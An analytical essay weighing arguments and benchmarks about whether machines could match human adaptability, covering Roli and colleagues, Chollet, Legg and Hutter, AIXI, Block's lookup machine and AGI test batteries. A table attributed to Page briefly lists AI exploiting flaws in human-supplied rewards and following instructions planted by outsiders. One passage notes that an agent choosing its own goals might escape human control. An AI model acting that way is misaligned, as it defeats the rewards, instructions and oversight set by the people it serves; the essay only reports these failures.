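The fact that a computer follows rules does not support the argument's claim that it can reach only conclusions logically implied by what it was told. Like Turing's child machine, a program can learn things from experience that its rules do not imply. When trying to open a coconut, for example, it can make a random movement and repeat it if the shell cracks.

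The second premise is also ambiguous about what the designer has to define in advance. Roli and colleagues describe a riddle with rows of digits that is solved by counting closed loops, two in an 8 and one in a 6. A program that receives the digits only as numbers can't find the loops, but one that receives a photograph can, because the loops are in the pixels even if nobody has defined a loop for it. The camera has a fixed set of pixels, but an eye also has a fixed set of light-sensitive cells.

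The same is true of actions. Anything a robot could do with an engine block is a sequence of motor movements. Its designers fixed the range of those movements, which included cracking a coconut even though no one had thought of it. Roli and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply. They say that the algorithm and the way people train it implicitly give even a deep-learning system its categories. But if "implicitly" covers everything the robot's sensors could register and its motors could do, this limit excludes nothing that the robot could physically do.

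The more serious difficulty is how long the discovery would take. Random movement is hopeless for all but the simplest tasks, and Roli and colleagues are right that a reward at the end gives little guidance along the way. People don't start from random movement either. Someone who has dropped plates on a tiled floor and cracked walnuts with a stone has learned something about hard edges and brittle shells, and would try the engine block early. She guesses from similarity and then tests the guess. A crow or a chimpanzee may do something like this.

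Trained networks can make this kind of guess because they represent an object as a long series of numbers, which nobody chose by hand, rather than as a list of uses. The numbers for an engine block may resemble those for a piston in some respects and those for a large stone in others. The resemblance to a stone can affect what the network suggests, even if no training example mentioned engine blocks and coconuts together. Roli and colleagues object that an algorithm that keeps improving engine blocks as paperweights will never discover that they can crack coconuts. This is true of a program that represents nothing else, but a network that has learned about thousands of objects has a better chance. Experiments, including tests on robots, are needed to show whether it is good enough at finding such uses. The coconut example has been in print since 2022, so a language model that suggests it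 may be repeating its training data.

Roli and colleagues go further and conclude that some behavior of organisms is not computable. If so, the earlier premise that a computer can work out what a person's brain and body do is false. But a simulation of a person's molecules would contain only the laws by which they move, not a list of uses for an engine block. If those laws are computable, the simulated person, in a simulated kitchen, could discover the coconut trick just as a real one could. To rebut this argument, Roli and colleagues would have to name a physical process that the simulation gets wrong, and they don't.

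They appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture everything a living system might do. They compare this to Gödel's theorem and accept that one can always extend the model to cover a behavior it missed, though the process never ends. Like Landgrebe and Smith's objection, this argument counts mainly against a model that stops learning.

### Relevance realization

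In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger and four coauthors, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, make the frame problem the center of the argument. Relevance realization is their term for how an organism picks out what matters and so turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. For example, a woman comes home and feels that something is wrong in her kitchen, but she has no definite problem to solve until she notices that the refrigerator has stopped humming. Then she can ask whether the cause is the plug or a fuse. Jaeger and his coauthors argue that rules of inference apply only once a problem is well defined, and that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms reach that point. They think all organisms can do this, even bacteria.

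Jaeger makes the same point more bluntly in a blog essay excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*. He writes that algorithms learn only from data that people have already organized, whereas organisms learn directly from the physical world. He concludes that living beings will always have to frame problems for algorithms.

Developers train a model on a well-defined problem, such as predicting the next word, but the model may have to learn to deal with ill-defined problems to do well at it. For example, if a woman types that her kitchen has seemed strange since last night, she has not defined a problem, but a language model can still ask whether the refrigerator is running. Jaeger could say that the model learned this from people who had framed such problems before. But an apprentice electrician also learns from other people which questions to ask,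 and we don't conclude from this that she can't frame a problem.

Evolution may be another example. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants. This criterion is fairly simple, yet it produced creatures that find out for themselves what matters. Roli and colleagues would reject the comparison, because they deny that any algorithm can reproduce evolution's creativity. They cite Avida, a simulation in which small programs compete, reproduce and mutate. These programs can evolve to feed on new things, including one another, but only on things the programmers made usable as food. According to Roli and colleagues, simulations of this kind always stop becoming more complex at some point. This is some evidence for their view, but the reason may instead be that the simulated worlds have been too small and simple to reward much more complexity.

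### Self-maintenance and goals

Roli and colleagues attribute the limits of algorithms to their lack of goals of their own. A cell makes the enzymes that drive its chemistry, and that chemistry supplies the materials for more enzymes and for the membrane that holds the cell together. Each part exists because of the others, and the cell dies if the process stops. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A cell that can also control how it interacts with its surroundings can treat some things as good for it and others as bad. Roli and colleagues hold that goals begin with this ability, and that without goals nothing is relevant or an affordance. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

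Roli and colleagues contrast organisms with AI agents, whose outputs, they say, depend entirely on inputs and not on the system's own history. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's weights and context are such a history, and that the paper's phrase for an organism's history is an obscure way of talking about memory. That is a little unfair, since Roli and colleagues mean that an organism's past activity has built the organism itself. But memory is the part that learning needs. An agent that updates its weights as it works can respond differently to the same input on Friday than it did on Monday, because of what happened in between.

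Adaptability, as defined here, also does not require an agent to choose its own goals. The woman at the board game did not pick the game, and the rules defined winning, but she still had to learn how to win. Many people spend their working lives learning tasks that someone else set. But over a lifetime people choose much of what they learn, and an agent that only waited for instructions might learn a narrower range of skills. Engineers can partly address this by giving the agent a very general goal. Page mentions models that assign value to an agent's ability to influence what it perceives, which gives the agent a reason to explore without a particular task.

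A goal probably also doesn't have to originate with the agent to count as its own. Roli and colleagues object that designers choose what a learning program tries to maximize, but people don't choose to feel hunger or pain either. They inherit these from their ancestors. In Roli and colleagues' view, the difference is that an organism's needs arise from the work of maintaining itself. That difference is real, but showing that learning depends on it would take a further argument, and bacteria, which maintain themselves very well, learn very little.

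Self-maintenance might not require living tissue. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) argues that other materials should be able to reproduce the powers of organic compounds, though he considers it possible but unlikely that none can match the speed and compactness of the brain's chemistry. Roli and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to AI based on Turing machines. They do not rule out robots made from biological cells, which would still be artificial agents.

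### What a machine with something at stake would need

Page's theory falls between these positions. Like Roli and colleagues, Page thinks that a fully adaptive system must have something at stake, but in Page's view the system doesn't have to make its own parts, and it can run on silicon if it performs the right computations. Its continued operation must depend on its own activity. A thermostat has nothing at stake, because it keeps working whatever the temperature of the room. A robot that had to keep finding its charger to avoid shutting down for good would at least come closer. Page cites robots by Lewis and Cañamero (2016) whose behavior depends on an internal state related to survival, which suggests that engineers can build something like this.

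To decide which computations are needed, Page looked for functions that organisms can't survive without, that appear in distantly related species, that evolution has preserved, and that do not break down into simpler functions on the list. Page identified six, using as a rule of thumb whether an amoeba could perform the function. Page excluded escaping from danger because it combines several other functions, such as judging that something is harmful and working out where it is.

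| Operation | What it does | Example in an amoeba | Failure in current AI that Page links to its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arouse | Matches effort to demand | Changes its metabolism when food or a threat is near | Equal effort on easy and hard questions |
| Orient | Selects what deserves attention | Follows chemical gradients | Distraction by irrelevant text |
| Valence | Rates things as good or bad for the system | Moves toward food and away from irritants | Exploiting flaws in a reward that people supplied |
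| Position | Keeps track of where the system is | Lines up its body with a gradient | Losing its place in a long task |
| Boundary | Separates the system from everything else | Controls what crosses its membrane | Following instructions planted by an outsider |
| Attune | Adjusts to experience | Responds less to a repeated stimulus | No lasting learning after training |

The list is a useful description of what an agent would need to look after itself in a changing world. It is only a hypothesis about why current AI fails, because Page reports no experiment and acknowledges that each failure already has an ordinary engineering explanation. The definition is also a problem, because Page counts a system as adaptive only if it has to maintain itself. An agent that had nothing at stake but learned new tasks as widely and quickly as a person would therefore not refute the theory, even though it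 would have human-level adaptability if it kept and reused what it learned.

Page's most testable claim is that the six operations work only as an integrated set, so engineers can't produce an adaptive system by adding them one at a time. Developers are already adding some separately, for example by letting models use more computation on harder questions. It would count against the claim if such additions kept making agents better at learning unfamiliar tasks.

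Developers may also have reasons not to give a machine a stake in its own survival. Roli and colleagues point out that an artificial agent that really chose its own goals would, by definition, not be aligned with human interests. They add that people might not be able to control it.

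## The view that "human level" is the wrong measure

The critics discussed so far treat human adaptability as the standard and deny that a machine could meet it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the standard itself. They argue that people are specialists who mistake their own range for generality, and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal instead. A system with it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The researchers would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks.

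This goal is meant to replace artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which researchers define in many competing ways. Goldfeder and his coauthors think all these definitions fail. Some require a machine to do every possible task, which no machine could. Others cover only human tasks, so they are not really general. Others list what a system must already be able to do, and checking that would take an endless series of tests.

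### People as specialists

Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, has no chance against a modern chess program, and such a program is no longer hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by comparison with other people, who are bad at it. Walking across a cluttered room is hard for a robot but feels easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it. Our intelligence feels general to us, they argue, because we can't perceive our blind spots.

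Chess is a doubtful example because it shows how well people end up playing, not how they learn. A grandmaster reaches that level in perhaps tens of thousands of games, while programs that taught themselves needed millions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives better evidence for the same view. People asked to join a few points on a page by the shortest route quickly find one that is nearly the best. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at packing flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and helpless in four dimensions. Human learning seems to have built-in assumptions that suit an animal finding its way around.

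In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disputed LeCun's claim on X. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men argued that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are general in the way Turing machines are, since they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

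Every machine, like every person, can learn only a sliver of the possible rules. Storing an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no answer for each string of 100 binary digits would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits of memory, or about 10³⁰. A superhuman adaptable intelligence would face the same limit, so the size of the sliver doesn't show that people are unusually narrow.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and his coauthors also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone wants to find a prize by opening as few boxes as possible. If she opens them from left to right, she finds a prize in the first box in four of the eight cases, needs two boxes in two cases, needs all three in one case, and finds nothing in one case. The counts are the same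 if she starts from the right, or if she lets the contents of one box decide which she opens next.

The theorem extends this to every search method that never checks the same place twice. For any two such methods *a* and *b*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*).

Here *f* is a problem, which assigns a value to every place one could look, and *d* is a possible series of results from the first *m* checks. Both sums run over all possible problems. When every problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average, including one that checks places at random.

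Counting every problem equally is a very strong condition, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a hundred boxes, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than a plain list of the contents. The rest contain almost nothing to learn. Chollet points out that the problems we meet are not a fair sample of all possible ones, since the laws of physics make our universe a specialized environment. If prizes tend to lie next to each other, for example, it makes sense to look beside the last one found.

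The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on average across every possible problem, weighted equally, but it leaves open the possibility of a learner that matches people at everything people can learn. It also implies that any successful learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, which is why Chollet regards the assumptions people are born with as the source of their learning ability rather than a limit on it.

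Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should outperform a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, because that system has almost none for each. They say the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did so well partly because its designers concentrated on that one task.

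This is a reasonable argument about how to get the best performance on a task, but a weaker one against broad learners. It works best if the tasks have nothing in common, but learning to read helps with both law and cookery. Goldfeder and his coauthors accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they conflict. They also accept that a single system might match the specialists if it had specialized parts and sent each task to the right one. That system would still be one agent that had learned many things. An agent with human-level adaptability also wouldn't have to beat AlphaFold, since no person can. People cover the human range with a brain that uses about 20 watts, so finite energy doesn't rule out human-level adaptability.

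### A measure that does not mention people

The best-known attempt to do without a human standard is the formula that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

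The agent π is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment μ takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

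Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Almost everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. An agent that tends to expect the simpler pattern will score better on their measure.

A small example shows how the sum works. On each turn an agent presses left or right and can earn at most 2^(−*k*) on turn *k*, so a perfect run earns ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which totals 1. One agent, Stubborn, always presses left. The other, Switcher, starts with left, then repeats a press if it earned a reward and changes if it didn't. The program lengths in the table are invented, and the alternation game is one of Legg and Hutter's examples.

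| Environment | Program length | Weight | Stubborn earns | Switcher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every right press pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A press pays if it differs from the one before | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Left pays from turn 2, but one right press ends all rewards | 6 | 1/64 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the alternation game, for instance, Switcher presses left, right, right, left, left, right, and so on. It earns a reward on every second turn, for a total of ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = ⅓. Switcher's score is the weighted sum of its rewards, ⅛ × ½ + 1/16 × ⅓ = 1/12, or about 0.083. Stubborn's score is 1/64 × ½ = 1/128, or about 0.008. Switcher scores about ten times higher because it can learn a little in the simpler environments. The real sum also includes infinitely many other environments.

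On this measure Deep Blue scores very low, because it is superb at chess but would miss the simplest pattern anywhere else. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses, which fits the view of people as specialists.

Goldfeder and his coauthors nevertheless reject this definition too, as infeasible. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't support them, because Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't weight all environments equally, as Legg and Hutter had already pointed out. The formula could still be useful as a scale even though no finite machine could do well in every computable environment.

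### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It starts with every environment that a program can describe, giving simpler ones more weight. On each turn, it compares each environment's predictions with what has happened so far and adjusts the weights accordingly. It then considers every possible future, calculates each action's expected reward, and takes the action with the highest.

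No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Even without this problem, the planning would be infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible observations on each turn, looking fifty turns ahead means considering 4⁵⁰ futures, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is also hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approach its value in the limit.

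A deeper problem with the reference machine is that a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose that on a second machine the three programs in the table have lengths of 7, 8 and 2. Stubborn's score rises to 1/8 and Switcher's falls to 1/192, so Stubborn is now 24 times as "intelligent" as Switcher, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it can be as large as one likes. Their main construction, which they call a dogmatic prior, starts with any rule of behavior that a computer can follow, such as always pressing left. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward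 again once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. Because the environment is computable, a reference machine can give it any share of the total weight short of all of it.

Suppose the hell environment gets 99% of the weight. Breaking the rule then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so AIXI will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. While it obeys, the hell environment looks exactly like a normal one, so nothing AIXI observes makes the threat seem less likely, and it never learns that it could safely have pressed right.

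The problem arises because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A program that only predicts the next digit sees that digit whatever it guessed, so a bad starting assumption causes a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum with a badly chosen prior, and that any computable behavior, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from taking any action at all.

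More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But Leike and Hutter warn that the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous. They regard the reference machines behind their examples as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural one. Other critics don't accept the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

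The measure isn't neutral even though its formula leaves people out, because someone has to choose a reference machine, and that choice determines which environments matter most.

### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and practice

Chollet agrees with Goldfeder and his coauthors that people are specialists, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, far beyond what evolution prepared human bodies for, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. He concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range researchers can sensibly use for now.

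He also argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A program that simply stored a good response to a dense sample of situations could master any video game. His measure is therefore skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a learner gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His formula for a learner's intelligence over a range of tasks is

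*I* = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p* × GD / (P + E)].

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is the value someone places on reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training that would bring the learner to that level, each with probability *p*. P, E and GD are fractions of the length of the shortest program that succeeds at the task. P is the share of that program that the learner's starting knowledge provides. E is the share that training supplies as new information, so a repeated example adds nothing. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share still missing when the learner's starting knowledge is combined with the best program for the training examples.

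Suppose two people learn the same card game to the same standard, and the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 digits long. One is a novice. Her prior knowledge supplies 200 of those digits, practice supplies 300, and neither supplies the remaining 500, so her ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other is a veteran of a very similar game. His prior knowledge supplies 700 digits, practice supplies 200, and neither supplies the remaining 100, so his ratio is 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.11. They play equally well, but the novice's ratio is about nine times higher, which makes her result better evidence of an ability to learn.

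Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring the speed of learning, so by their measure the veteran would probably win, because he needed less practice. But their definition doesn't require correcting for what a system already knows, so a system whose developers had secretly trained it on a task would seem to learn it instantly. Speed is also ambiguous, since a program that plays itself a million times overnight learns quickly if we count hours but slowly if we count games. They call their definition closest to Chollet's, and they could improve it by adopting his denominator, which accounts for prior knowledge and experience.

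Chollet's formula cannot be computed exactly because it relies on shortest programs, and its values depend somewhat on the reference machine. He offers it as a foundation for designing tests, such as his ARC puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether this kind of efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts efficiency as one sign of it.

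Chollet's formula has a more specific gap as a measure of adaptability. For simplicity, he assumes that a learner starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. As it stands, it would measure how quickly the woman learned her first board game, but would not count her remembering it a month later or bidding sensibly in the next one.

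### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In 1995 the computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition uses neither a universal scale nor a human one. An agent has insufficient knowledge when it has to act without knowing enough to settle what to do. It has insufficient resources when it can't consider everything relevant in time, like Dennett's robots with the bomb. AIXI gets a perfect score on the universal measure but doesn't fit Wang's definition, because it has unlimited time to compute.

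Legg and Hutter, who quote the definition, object to its clause about resources. They argue that the clause is superfluous if every real agent has limited resources, and wrong if some new kind of computer removed the limits, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They would even count a huge table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it performed well enough.

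The rat is a good argument against rating agents by brain size, but Wang's definition instead describes the conditions that make adaptation difficult. With unlimited time, an agent would still have to learn, but it would never have to decide what to ignore, and much of the frame problem would disappear. An account of what machines could do within the limits of computation should include those limits. The weakness of Wang's definition, at least as stated in that one sentence, is that it provides no scale. A mouse and a person both adapt with too little knowledge and time, and the definition doesn't show how much they differ in adaptability.

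### A stated range of tasks

"Human-level adaptability" would mean the same thing even if one person could learn only a very small part of all possible tasks. Engineers rate engines in horsepower without supposing that horses are the strongest things there are, and human adaptability can likewise serve as a yardstick without anyone believing that people can learn everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Chollet that intelligence which is general only "in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. That may be a good reason to drop the word "general", but it doesn't make human adaptability the wrong measure. Their warning that human tasks are too narrow a goal is more convincing. An agent might transform medicine without being able to learn to cook or drive, so falling short of human adaptability wouldn't show that it was weak or unimportant.

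Which measure is better depends partly on its purpose. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also complains that existing definitions are too centered on people, and proposes one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. But Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, treats such definitions as more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. A laboratory deciding what to build may well prefer to measure how fast a system learns valuable tasks, while someone asking whether a machine could adapt as people do has to compare it with people.

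The proposed replacement also depends on human standards. It covers tasks outside the human range only if they have utility, which Goldfeder and his coauthors leave undefined. They mention economic value and society's agreement as possible measures, but both depend on what people want. Their definition also includes every task that people can do, so an agent that met it could learn to do at least as much as people can, though it might need more experience. A proof that no machine could learn everything a person can would therefore refute their proposal too.

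## Criteria that would show human-level adaptability

The objections covered so far suggest what a test comparing an agent with people should measure. Van Rooij and colleagues doubt that a machine could acquire human-like behavior in a realistic time, so the test should measure how quickly an agent learns something unfamiliar. The objections of Dreyfus and of Landgrebe and Smith apply mainly to systems that stop learning, so the test should also check whether the agent's improvements last. And since Roli and colleagues think no algorithm could discover a new use for an engine block, the test should put the agent in a world where nobody has listed the possibilities.

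If an agent running on an ordinary computer matched people on all these criteria, these critics would be wrong about adaptability. Penrose might still be right that human thought depends on noncomputable physics, but learning as people do would not require such physics. An agent's failure would show much less, because a better agent might pass later.

### Turing's test

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The test is broad because the judge can ask about anything. She could explain an invented card game and see how well the machine plays it. But the test doesn't require her to teach the machine anything new, and most conversation draws on what it already knows. A machine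 that couldn't retain new learning overnight could also pass, since the test lasts only minutes.

Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a very stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

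### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's main objection, which rests on the lookup machine described earlier, would apply even if judges never made mistakes. Programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every reply beforehand.

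A test of learning would not expose this machine. If the list covered a month, it would include conversations in which the judge teaches a game and plays it again four weeks later, so the machine would seem to remember. Block extends the idea to a robot, whose sensors could register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

The difficulty is the size of the list, even for a short test. Suppose the judge types 100 words during a five-minute test. English is predictable enough that each word carries about five bits of information, as if chosen from 32 equally likely options. The judge could therefore type about 32¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, different sequences of words, and the machine would need a stored reply for each.

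Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares such numbers with the storage capacity of the universe. He imagines storing one bit in each of the smallest regions that could hold one, throughout all the space that could have affected a given place since the big bang, which gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Even when he rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, the table could cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A stricter limit, based on a region's surface area rather than its volume, lowers the capacity to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which the judge could exceed with about 80 words.

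The machine also has to retrieve its replies in time, and no signal travels faster than light. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that this limit reduces the longest test such a machine could pass to about 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine filling a sphere a mile in radius could only pass a test of less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

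Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and Shieber accepts this. Block adds that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. Since "in principle" here means possible under the laws of physics, size alone rules out a pure lookup table.

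More practically, Block suggests combining a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. People often misread questions or lose interest, so such a machine might do as well as most of them. Suppose, as in Shieber's sampling argument, that a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, and a judge picks *k* of them at random. The probability that it handles more than three-quarters of her sample is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 when *k* is 100 and 1 in 10²⁷ when *k* is 1,000. This bound holds only if the choice is random and the developers can't predict it. Shieber adds that a transcript proves little to anyone else, because a reader can't tell whether the judge kept to questions she knew the machine could answer.

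A language model isn't a table of this kind either, because a trillion 16-bit weights could store a separate reply to every possible line of questioning only up to about nine words. But the model may still rely heavily on memorized passages, so testers need tasks that did not exist when developers trained it.

### Jobs, coffee and college

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he suggests measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test covers a very wide range of skills, including physical ones. But a thousand specialized programs, each built by engineers who had spent years on one job, could together pass it without any of them being adaptable.

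A machine can also take over a job without learning to do what the worker did. In a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that new technology often transforms the whole process. A ticket machine, for instance, replaces a clerk but can't advise a passenger who has missed the last train. To measure adaptability, Nilsson's test would have to give one agent several unfamiliar jobs in turn and record how much training it needed for each.

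*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) notes that critics find Turing's test too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world. The coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a home it has not seen before, avoids both complaints. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) traces it to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage this. The robot would have to find the kitchen, work out how to open an unfamiliar coffee machine, and find a clean mug, perhaps in the dishwasher. However, developers who know the task in advance could train the robot in thousands of simulated kitchens, so a robot that passes might still be unable to do a different task, such as making toast.

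MIRI also lists Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. This is closer to a test of adaptability, because a degree takes years and later courses build on earlier ones. But if the robot had read all the textbooks during training, its degree might reflect what it already knew when it enrolled.

### Scores for many abilities

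More recent proposals grade systems on many abilities at once. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The framework includes metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, but it rates capabilities rather than processes and sets no limit on the experience a system may use. Two systems can therefore reach the same level even if one needed a week of practice and the other a million simulated years. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a list of aspects of human cognition that a system should match.

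*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures progress towards it with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

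Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. This part of the test measures, for example, whether a system can recall what it discussed with someone yesterday, or apply a format a user taught it earlier in the week. The scores are more than a year old, so they don't describe the models of late 2026. A new score would also depend on whether notes saved by a harness count as the system's own memory.

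The weights don't suit a test of adaptability. A system that remembered nothing from one day to the next could still score 90%. The item called "adaptation", which requires a system to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses, counts for only 1%, and physical skills aren't counted at all.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however high its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses such gaps with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so that one very low score pulls down the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44, but if a tiny number replaces the zero, the geometric mean is about 2. This makes gaps visible, but it still measures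 the abilities a system has rather than how it acquired them.

Davis worries more generally about giving machines tests that psychologists designed to tell people apart. Such tests rest on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can define rare words can almost certainly follow a simple recipe, but a program that can define them might not be able to. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, also in a chapter for the OECD, prefers to compare knowledge and skills in particular fields, using tests like those for licensed occupations. This requires fewer assumptions about general ability, but a licensing exam doesn't show how long the candidate studied.

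### Counting the settings people choose

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes measuring how little human tuning a system needs. When engineers apply a learning system to a new problem, they choose settings such as how far to adjust the weights after each error. Kriuk's adaptivity index is

α = (1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) × ρ.

Here *h* is the average number of settings people must choose per task for the system being evaluated, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a specialized, hand-tuned system, and ρ is the evaluated system's performance as a fraction of the specialized one's. If the specialized system needs 50 settings, and a more general one needs 5 and performs 90% as well, the general system's index is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

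Kriuk treats the wording of a prompt, the instructions someone gives a language model, as another setting, so the index counts human help that many tests ignore. But the index leaves out experience. A system that needed no settings but ten million practice games would score a perfect 1 if it matched the specialized system. Block's table would also score 1, if anyone could build it. Kriuk's written definition excludes systems that do nothing to reconfigure themselves for a new task, but the formula doesn't. The count also treats all settings alike, although one may matter more than twenty others. Kriuk calls the count crude and admits that developers could game it by fixing the settings during training.

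### What a sound test needs

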